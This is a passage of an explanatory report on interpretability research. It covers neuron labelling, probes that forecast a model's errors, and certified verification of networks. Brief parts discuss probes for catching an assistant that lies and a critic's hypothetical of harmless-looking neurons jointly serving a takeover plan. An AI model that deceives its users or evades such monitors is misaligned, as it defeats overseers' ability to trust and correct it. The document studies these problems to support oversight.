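Cammarata then studied Qwen3-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights. In preliminary audits, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

The 90% measures something different from the 1.7% figure from 2023 that many people compared it with. The earlier figure came from a project, started by Cammarata at OpenAI, that tried to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The two figures come from different models and tools, and the 1.7% is a share of neurons while the 90% is a share of poles. A neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole would count as two successes in the new audit. The 2023 project scored how well an automatically written description predicted a neuron's activations, while the new audit measures whether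 a pole has one main job.

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Since GPT-2 XL has not changed, the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools, a different standard or both, but the two figures cannot show how much each contributed.

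The standard leaves a lot to judgement. A neuron that fires most strongly on the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Whether a reader sees one job or possibly several depends on whether they count the weak activations. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and warns against reading them as precise.

### What the critics said

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Nanda calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay used too loose a definition of a neuron with one meaning, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. The objection is serious because a clever investigator can often think of something that unites a random collection of texts.

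Cammarata's essay partly answers this. He writes that it matters little whether two closely related idioms count as one job or two, and that it matters more why they share a neuron. An investigator has a chance of working out the connection if they share it because the network treats them alike, but there is no connection to find if the network put them together arbitrarily. The distinction is sensible, but it still requires evidence that the connection comes from the network and not from the investigator.

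Other critics were harsher, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

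Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right. A person could know the main meaning of nine in ten words in a foreign-language contract and still not know what it obliges anyone to do. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the work was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### The technical paper

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. The paper covers a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks, the "experts", for each token.

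They first tested how many neurons the model needs at any moment. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token raised the model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, by only 2.9%. A neuron's strong activations therefore account for most of its effect on the model's predictions, and researchers can also describe these activations best. The team then traced which earlier neurons made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

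To address the worry about clever descriptions, the team had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether it could predict the neuron's activity. Given the description, a model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the strength of strong activations token by token. When the researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with these estimates, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

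This is much better evidence than the essay's percentages, because a description that only sounds good would fail such tests. But 95% accuracy means less when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. The judge will correctly flag 95 of the 100 passages and wrongly flag 495 others, so only about one in six of its positive predictions will be right. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

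### Checks by other researchers

Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, published a separate study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. For both of these seemingly unrelated inputs, the neuron promotes the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

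Their result supports Cammarata's view that many neurons only appeared to mix unrelated concepts. It does not confirm his 90% figure, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another without combining them. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

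Neurons were also of some use as detectors. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by their descriptions usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had the same weakness.

Whether a network needs only a few neurons at a time also depends on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed when each was allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. The Qwen model in Goodfire's paper needed about 7.8% of the neurons in its chosen experts. In the Gemma 3 family, which has no separate experts, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token. Investigators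 may therefore have more to read in larger networks, even if the neurons are easier to label.

A label's accuracy may also depend on the text the researchers used. A label that works on ordinary web pages might fail on gibberish, or on a message written to trick the assistant into paying. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked Goodfire to describe its data and test such inputs, because unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations was one of the original reasons for looking inside models. Anthropic's researchers had raised a similar concern about Claude 3 Sonnet.

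Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably do not use superposition in their neurons, because interference between features would cause too much noise, but probably do use it in the residual stream. If she is right, researchers could read many neurons one at a time but would still have to untangle the signals that pass between them.

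### From labels to rules

Suppose the engineers correctly label two of the refund assistant's neurons. One outputs 1 if the customer has a receipt and 0 otherwise. The other outputs 1 if she bought the item less than 30 days ago and 0 otherwise. A later neuron adds the two outputs and approves the refund if the sum exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the customer needs both a receipt and a recent purchase, as the shop's policy requires. With a threshold of 0.5, either is enough. With the same 0.5 threshold but a weight of zero on the connection from the second neuron, only the receipt counts. The labels are correct in all three cases, but the shop would refund different customers in each.

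With two neurons, the engineers could settle this by testing all four on/off combinations. A real model has far more neurons to check. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons in each layer for every token. In a model with 40 layers, that would be 12,800 neurons per token, which form about 82 million pairs. Most of these pairs have no important joint effect, and circuit tracing helps researchers find the ones that do.

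Cammarata is hopeful about this larger task. He compares it to a crossword, in which every answer narrows down the ones around it. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries about combinations of neurons that nobody thinks to examine. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might both have accurate, harmless labels and still be part of a plan to take over the world when they fire together.

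## Do measurements inside the network predict new behaviour?

Labels for the refund assistant's neurons would be most valuable if they helped engineers forecast what it will do. The shop wants three kinds of forecast, and a measurement that helps with one may be useless for another. When the assistant has refused a claim, the shop wants to know whether the refusal is right. Before the shop starts keeping receipts for a year, it wants to know whether the assistant will judge late claims by the receipt or by the date, since past claims fit both rules. Before the shop lets customers use a new model, it wants to know whether that model will misbehave at all.

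### Training a probe

Probes are the simplest tool for judging a single answer. Engineers could train one on a single layer's activations from 1,000 past decisions that staff have marked right or wrong. A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability that the decision is right:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

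Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the assistant's, so that p is high for right decisions and low for wrong ones.

Engineers rarely know in advance which layer to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes training a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position. The researchers set aside a fifth of the training data to choose the best probe, then ran that probe once on separate test data. If they had tried every probe on the test data and reported the highest score, that score would have been partly luck.

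The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A good score on familiar data is not enough to show that a probe can predict new behaviour. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), for example, trained probes on 90% of a set of multiple-choice questions and tested them on the other 10%. A test like this is unlikely to expose a probe that relies on a shortcut.

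### Wrong answers or hard questions?

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested probes on both familiar and new data. They had two open models write solutions to programming problems and then judge each solution with only "yes" or "no". They ran the programs to find out which solutions passed all their tests, and therefore which verdicts were right. They trained probes on solutions in one programming language and tested them on different problems, first in the same language and then in another. They compared the probes with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer.

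| Forecast | Model | Probe, same language | Probe, new language | Confidence, same language | Confidence, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program is correct | Qwen3-Coder | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| The program is correct | gpt-oss | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| The model's verdict is right | Qwen3-Coder | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| The model's verdict is right | gpt-oss | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.542 | 0.536 |

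The probes clearly outperformed confidence in the familiar language, but much of that advantage disappeared in a new one. Changing the kind of problem hurt their performance more. Probes trained on programming contests and tested on practical tasks scored 0.480 and 0.478 at predicting whether a verdict was right, which is no better than guessing.

The probes had learned, in large part, which problems were hard. A probe that read Qwen's activations before the model had written any code scored 0.891, about the same as one that read them while the model judged the finished program (0.886). When the researchers compared only solutions to the same problem, the second probe's score fell to 0.553. The shop might learn from a similar probe that its assistant struggles with claims involving gifts from abroad, but not which of those claims it has got wrong. That would still help the shop decide which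 kinds of claim to give to its staff.

Results for other properties are mixed. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that correctness probes worked reasonably well on new sets of questions in the same field, especially mathematics, but did not consistently carry over to other fields. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 37.9% drop in performance when probes for the proficiency of language learners were tested on unfamiliar data. The probes had apparently learned to rely on a text's language and topic.

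McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had more success with probes that flag "high-stakes" conversations, those that might lead to serious harm. The probes were trained on artificial text and had an average AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data, about as good as medium-sized language models that read the conversations. What a conversation is about may be easier to detect than whether an answer is correct, because correctness can depend on facts the model doesn't have.

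### Wrong answers and lies

A probe for deception needs different training data. An employee can check the order to see whether a refund was wrong, but judging whether the assistant deceived anyone requires knowing what its own computation indicated. Researchers can instead instruct a model to lie and label those answers deceptive. However, the probe may then learn to detect the instruction, in which case it will miss lies the model tells without being instructed to.

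A probe that detects errors may not detect lies. Campos and colleagues cite work showing that a probe trained on correctness can track the model's judgement instead of the truth. Such a probe might catch an assistant that writes "no refund is due" when its activations indicate the opposite, but it would miss one that counts the return period from the wrong date, because that answer matches the assistant's judgement. A deception probe therefore needs to be tested on lies that arose differently from those in its training data, on honest mistakes, and on honest conversations about lying.

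### What a warning is worth

As with the descriptions of neurons that rarely fire, even an accurate probe gives mostly false alarms if bad answers are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one answer in 1,000 is bad. In 100,000 answers, the probe flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 warnings, about one in 12, are correct.

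AUROC does not reveal this problem because it compares one right answer with one wrong answer, regardless of how rare wrong answers are. If one answer in ten were wrong, the same probe would flag 9,500 wrong answers and 900 right ones, so more than nine in ten warnings would be correct.

Whether the rarer case is a problem depends on what the shop does with a warning. Automatically reversing every flagged decision would correct 95 bad decisions but spoil 999 good ones. Employees reviewing the flagged decisions at two minutes each would need about 36 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours to review all 100,000. Only about one in 20,000 of the decisions that the probe did not flag would be bad.

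The shop could also use the probe to decide when to run a slower check. Suppose a larger model examines the 1,094 flagged answers, catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It would pass about 86 bad answers and 10 good ones to the staff. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes on different answers. If both fail on claims in a foreign language, the second check will add much less. Probes suit the first stage because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway, and Campos and colleagues report that some companies already use them this way.

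### Is the network using its usual method?

An ordinary probe can use any activation that correlates with correct answers. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked instead for activations that the network uses to reach its answer. They reasoned that a model is more likely to answer a new question correctly if it is still using the method that works on familiar ones.

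One of their tasks asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with about 8 billion weights, whether an item's price lay between two amounts. To answer correctly, the model must work out whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. The researchers searched for directions in the activations that carried these intermediate results, using a trained form of activation patching. Let h₁ be the activations for one question and h₂ those for another. The method replaces h₁ with

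h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

The columns of the matrix R are the directions, and RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. Training adjusts R until copying this part from one question to another changes the answer as the intermediate result requires.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then tests a new question by copying its intermediate result into the model's runs on several questions that the model is known to have answered correctly. If the result is clear, those runs should give the answers it implies. If 14 of 16 do so, the new answer gets a score of 0.875. If the model never properly worked out whether the new price was above the lower limit, the copied numbers are likely to have less consistent effects.

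This method needs no examples of wrong answers for training, which would suit a shop whose assistant rarely makes mistakes. But it requires an extra run of the model for every question that receives the copied result. Value probing, an alternative, needs less computation. It trains a classifier to read the intermediate result along the same directions and treats an unclear reading as a sign of a wrong answer.

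The researchers used five tasks and changed each in two ways that should not affect the right answer. They added typing errors, for example, or wrote the prices in another currency format. In multiple-choice questions they replaced the letters A to D with the words Alpha to Delta. In Huang and colleagues' example from algebra, the model chose the correct answer, 4, when it was labelled B, but chose 6 when the labels were words. These are the AUROC scores for predicting right answers on the price task:

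| Method | Familiar questions | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The ordinary probe was the best of these on familiar questions and the worst on the new format. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. On average, its AUROC was 13.84% higher than those of earlier methods.

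Small choices in the method mattered, though. The simulation scores in the table come from a version that extracts the answer from the model's text. A version that used the probabilities of the first few words scored only 0.624 on the new currency format. The researchers also needed to know roughly how the model solves each task. They knew much less about how it answers exam questions on subjects from law to algebra. On familiar exam questions, the model's confidence scored slightly higher than simulation (0.810 against 0.785).

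Campos and colleagues tried both causal methods on code, with partial success. In a new programming language, value probing predicted whether Qwen's verdicts were right with an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe. On average, it beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. Randomly chosen directions did much worse, so searching for the right ones had helped. On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the alternatives. In a shift from contest problems to practical tasks, both causal methods scored below 0.5 on Qwen, while Qwen's confidence scored 0.552.

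The code study also shows that activations can control whether a model answers yes or no without indicating which answer is correct. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the chosen directions produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but a probe using those directions scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new programming language.

### 270 networks with the same training data

A forecast of the assistant's rule would cover many future claims. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created a simple version of this problem with strings of brackets. Half of the training strings were properly nested, like "(())". The rest had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like "(()". A network could classify them all correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Similarly, the assistant could match the shop's past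 decisions by checking either the date or the receipt.

The counting rule accepts the string "())(" because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because the third bracket closes something that was never opened. The researchers trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and tested each one on 1,000 strings of this kind. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they differed widely on the unfamiliar ones. Sixty-six accepted every unfamiliar string, which is consistent with the counting rule, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule would.

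Another 18 networks classified the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have used this rule on the familiar strings, because it would have given many wrong answers. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

To predict which rule each network would follow, the team studied its attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that control how much information it takes from each earlier token. They examined the heads at the end of each string, where the network gives its answer, and used only familiar strings. Some heads clearly distinguished positions where closing brackets so far outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. In "())(", the only such position is the third. A network that only counts brackets does not need to make this distinction.

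These heads were good evidence that a network followed the nesting rule. Of the networks with two or three layers that had such a head, 96% rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected most of those strings had one. On networks left out of the analysis, the heads predicted which ones followed the rule with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for a statistical model that used five general measures of attention.

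A predictor that used only the number of layers, the number of heads and a training setting called weight decay did even better, with an AUROC of 0.95. But on combinations of layers and weight decay that were absent from its training data, its AUROC fell to 0.54, while measurements of the heads scored 0.73 and the attention measures 0.75. Measuring the network's internals was therefore most useful when there was no record of similar networks.

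The approach also worked on 79 larger networks, with about 19 million weights each, that turned English statements into questions. The correct question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" is "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Heads that focused on the main auxiliary verb in familiar sentences predicted, with an AUROC of 0.76, which networks would correctly handle sentences like the one about the dog.

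### A sign is not always a cause

Li and colleagues then removed the attention patterns by making every head in the bracket networks attend equally to all earlier tokens. If the patterns carried out the nesting rule, the networks should have followed it less closely afterwards. Networks with heads that always attended most to the misplaced positions did. Other networks had heads that switched between misplaced and correct positions depending on how the string ended. These networks followed the rule more closely once the patterns were removed, so the switching heads had been interfering with the rule even though they were a sign of it.

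Similarly, a street full of fire engines is good evidence that a building has been damaged, but sending them away would make the damage worse.

Li and colleagues present the reversal as proof that this can happen, not as a general result. It appeared when they sorted the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. When they sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. In the networks that formed questions, removing the predictive heads made almost no difference.

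One case is still enough to show that predicting a network's behaviour is different from repairing it. Engineers can predict which rule a network will follow from any sign that reliably accompanies the rule, but to change the rule they need to know what the sign does. If the shop found an attention pattern that was common in assistants that wrongly approve late claims, deleting it could make the errors more frequent.

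Engineers could also misjudge how much a part matters. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on unfamiliar strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The researchers suggest that networks may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar data but fail elsewhere.

Causes still have an advantage as predictors, because a sign that is not a cause can stop working when circumstances change. Fire engines, for example, would become poor evidence of damage if the city began sending them to every false alarm. Huang and colleagues found that activations with a causal role were usually more reliable after a change. But in the same experiments, some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer and still predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether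 or not it goes on to answer correctly.

The shop would also struggle to copy the bracket experiment. Li and colleagues could find signs of each rule because they had hundreds of networks and knew how each one behaved on the unfamiliar strings. The shop has only one assistant, which is much larger than those networks, and may not know which rival rules to look for.

### Forecasts about whole models

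Two equally accurate image-recognition models may not work equally well when conditions change. *Inside-Out* proposes using circuits to predict which will keep working, both to choose a model before use and to monitor it afterwards.

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is a competition with a similar task, applied to language models that do mathematics. Entrants receive an olympiad-level problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still succeed on most of the changed versions. In one geometry problem, for example, the organisers can vary the lengths of a triangle's sides and compute the new answer automatically. They planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the test. Testing at least eight models on those 30 problems gives roughly 240 test cases.

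The organisers first tested two simple methods for entrants to improve on. On a sample of problems solved by a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights, a probe was right 58.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69.2% of the time. The reported uncertainties were 7.5 and 10.1 percentage points respectively, so the probe may have been no better than guessing. These results show that the task is hard, but not how well the best methods could do.

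The competition also leaves out borderline cases, where the model does not reliably solve the original problem or the changes have no consistent effect. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but a shop would have to deal with its borderline customers. The 240 test cases come from only 30 problems, so they provide less independent evidence than 240 separate problems would.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that findings about a model's internals could become part of how people evaluate it. To qualify, a finding must be open to disproof, other researchers must be able to reproduce it, and it must predict something. Their main example is a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man, a neuron that leads to the masculine form might represent "doctor" or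 "male", and only the first would show a bias about the profession. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors and about men who aren't doctors would show which one it represents.

They accept that many current methods do not meet this standard. Features often affect several behaviours, and an intervention that works on one input can fail on a similar one. The standard is demanding but fair, because the shop cannot use a description of the network to foresee problems if that description rules out no behaviour. The competition applies a version of the standard by making entrants commit to predictions about problems they cannot see.

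Brackets and olympiad problems don't test whether a model will misbehave, since a model could solve every variation of a problem and still deceive its users. To forecast misconduct the way Li and colleagues forecast rules, researchers would need many comparable models whose conduct in real use they already knew.

### When the measurement itself fails

The main objection to all these methods is that a probe or circuit found on known data may fail in the same new conditions as the model. A probe learns from examples, so it can learn shortcuts too. If most of the assistant's past mistakes involved gifts, the probe might learn to detect gifts rather than mistakes, and would then miss mistakes on ordinary purchases in the new country.

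There is plenty of evidence that measurements that work on familiar inputs can fail on new ones. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the model had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to. When the sentences were rephrased, an ordinary probe's score fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which means it was slightly more likely to score a wrong answer above a right one than the reverse. In the bracket networks, a quarter of the heads that switched their attention on familiar strings consistently attended to misplaced brackets on unfamiliar ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists poor performance under distribution shift as the limitation of the whole approach.

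Some methods kept working when conditions changed. Counterfactual simulation kept most of its accuracy when the currency format changed, the probes for high-stakes conversations worked on real data after training on artificial text, and the attention heads gave useful forecasts for unfamiliar training settings. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the methods that held up did so when the changes left the task the same. When the task changed from contest problems to practical programming, the causal methods failed too. A probe trained on the shop's home claims may therefore work better on a new receipt layout than on a new kind of claim.

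The model's confidence is not a safe alternative either. In the code study, it predicted the model's verdicts almost as well in a new programming language as in the original one, but it predicted them poorly in both. In Huang and colleagues' price task, it became much less informative after the currency format changed.

The shop would need to retest the probe in the new country, because small changes in its accuracy have large effects. Suppose it now catches only 60% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. In 100,000 answers, 100 of them bad, it would give 60 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones, so only about one warning in 84 would be correct.

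Employees could quickly detect the rise in false alarms, because they would expect about 50 warnings in 1,000 correct decisions instead of 10. It would be much harder to notice that the probe was catching a smaller share of bad answers, because bad answers are rare. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the shop would have to check about 100,000 decisions to find 100 errors on which to test the probe. The shop could write difficult claims to provoke errors sooner, but these would only test how well the probe catches kinds of mistake that somebody had already thought of.

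## Can consistent behaviour be proved?

The shop's tests covered only the claims its employees ran. A certificate is a proof that a system's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. If claims consisted only of a few yes-or-no facts, the shop could get a certificate by running a deterministic assistant on every possible claim. It can't do this when a claim includes a number that can take any value in a range, so researchers calculate with the whole range at once.

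A certificate covers only the property it states. Suppose engineers prove that the assistant's decision on a claim stays the same if the price changes by less than $5. That proof would still hold if the assistant ignored the 30-day limit and wrongly paid a 45-day-old claim at every price in the range. The proof also applies to only one set of weights, so the engineers would have to repeat it after an update.

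### Pushing a range through a network

Suppose a tiny network scores claims from two inputs between 0 and 1: how legible the receipt is (x₁) and how much of the return period is left (x₂). It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is known as a ReLU. The shop pays if the score y is at least 0.75. When both inputs are 0.5, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and y is 1, so the shop pays. The engineers want to know whether it would still pay if each input could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. They can work out bounds in three steps:

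1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so h₁ does too.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The score is at least the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, or 0.6, and at most 1.2.

A few additions are enough to prove a lower bound of 0.6 on the score for infinitely many claims, but this does not show that the score always reaches 0.75. The true minimum is 0.8. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.6.

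This error can grow quickly with depth. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers, a and b, with their sum and their difference. After two layers the results are 2a and 2b. If a and b are each uncertain by 0.1, the results are uncertain by 0.2, but interval arithmetic doubles the uncertainty at each layer and gives 0.4. After 20 such layers, the range it gives is 1,024 times too wide.

### Tighter bounds and exact answers

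Engineers can do better if they keep track of how each hidden unit depends on the inputs. When z is between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, z) is never more than 0.5z + 0.1. Replacing h₂ with this straight line gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1

The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0.4, where it equals 0.7. This is tighter than 0.6 but still not enough.

Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer. If x₁ is at least x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.8. The shop would therefore pay every claim in the range.

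Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that often avoids checking most of these cases. It searches for an input that breaks the stated limit, and if none exists, the limit is proved. The search temporarily lets a ReLU's output be wrong for its input, corrects these errors as it goes, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when necessary (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026). Katz and colleagues tested the method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The method could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

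### How large a network can the tools handle?

Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine straight-line bounds with case splitting and run on graphics chips. The ACAS Xu networks, with 300 hidden units each, are now easy to check. Some of the original proofs took days or never finished, but three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

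The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network. The properties covered changes to the image that ranged from altering one pixel to slightly altering every pixel. A language model with 8 billion weights is about 58 times as large.

The number of weights is only a rough guide to how hard a proof will be. Two vision Transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights each, yet α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of 200 properties for them. Each property was that the classification would stay the same if every colour value changed by at most 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. The organisers had removed the easiest cases, so the success rate on ordinary pictures would be higher. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200, but the test contained too few properties known to be false to show whether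 its results were right.

Training a network to be easier to verify can make it less accurate. In the competition, one network that sorted small pictures into ten kinds of object classified 83.5% of them correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, it was right and α,β-CROWN could prove that changing the colour values by up to two steps would not alter the answer. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps, classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

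The tools can also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, which its creators built mostly with Anthropic's Claude over two months, gave none. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so an output proved to stay just within a limit could still cross it. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

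Some researchers are trying to extend these methods to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies one to GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, to show that small changes to its internal numbers would not alter the next token. At one size of change, it certified 54% of the sampled texts. Some of those certificates were wrong, so the researchers increased a safety factor from 1.5 to 2, which reduced the certified share to 40%. They then found no wrong certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is useful evidence, but it does not prove that the certificates are correct, because the safety factor was chosen for passing tests.

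### Proof by adding noise

For larger image classifiers, researchers can use randomised smoothing, which treats the network as a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to build a smoothed classifier from an ordinary one. The method adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, and the smoothed classifier returns the answer the ordinary classifier gives most often on those copies.

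Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the share of all possible noisy copies that get the winning answer. If p is above one half, the answer cannot change within a distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

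Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary between its two answers. If 99% of a picture's noisy copies fall on the correct side of that boundary, the picture must be 2.33 standard deviations of the noise, or 1.16 units, away from it. Any other picture less than 1.16 units from the original still has more than half of its noisy copies on the correct side.

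Because p has to be estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only at a stated confidence level. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, then by the rule of three p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and R is about 1.37. Ten thousand matching answers would raise R only to about 1.72. Each certified decision needs many runs of the network. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, which may be less accurate than the original.

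The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A typical input for a large classifier has 150,528 of these values. Within a radius of 1.16, one value can change completely, or all of them can change by about 0.003, less than one step on a 255-step scale. Cohen and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that classified 49% of the pictures correctly with a certified radius of 0.5.

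The distance between two images can differ from how large the change looks to a person. Moving a fine black-and-white checkerboard one pixel to the side changes every value by 1, a distance of 388. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), the usual form of smoothing certifies only round regions, though researchers have developed versions for other shapes.

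### Why the radius does not cover rewording

A customer can replace the word "return" with another, add a sentence or leave one out, but she cannot change a word by 0.003. Engineers could add noise to the numbers that represent the tokens inside the network, but a radius measured in those numbers has no direct meaning for customers. A harmless paraphrase may lie outside the radius, while a change that reverses the meaning, such as adding "not", may lie inside it.

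One of the competition's tests shows how far researchers have got in proving consistent behaviour on sentences. Its makers took sentences, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human, and reworded them without changing the meaning. A language model turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and the makers drew the smallest box containing all the versions of a sentence. The tools had to prove that a small classifier gave the intended answer everywhere in the box. The two best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

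Many points in such a box may not correspond to any real sentence, so a counterexample found there may never occur in use. A customer's next paraphrase may also fall outside a certified box. The proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced its inputs.

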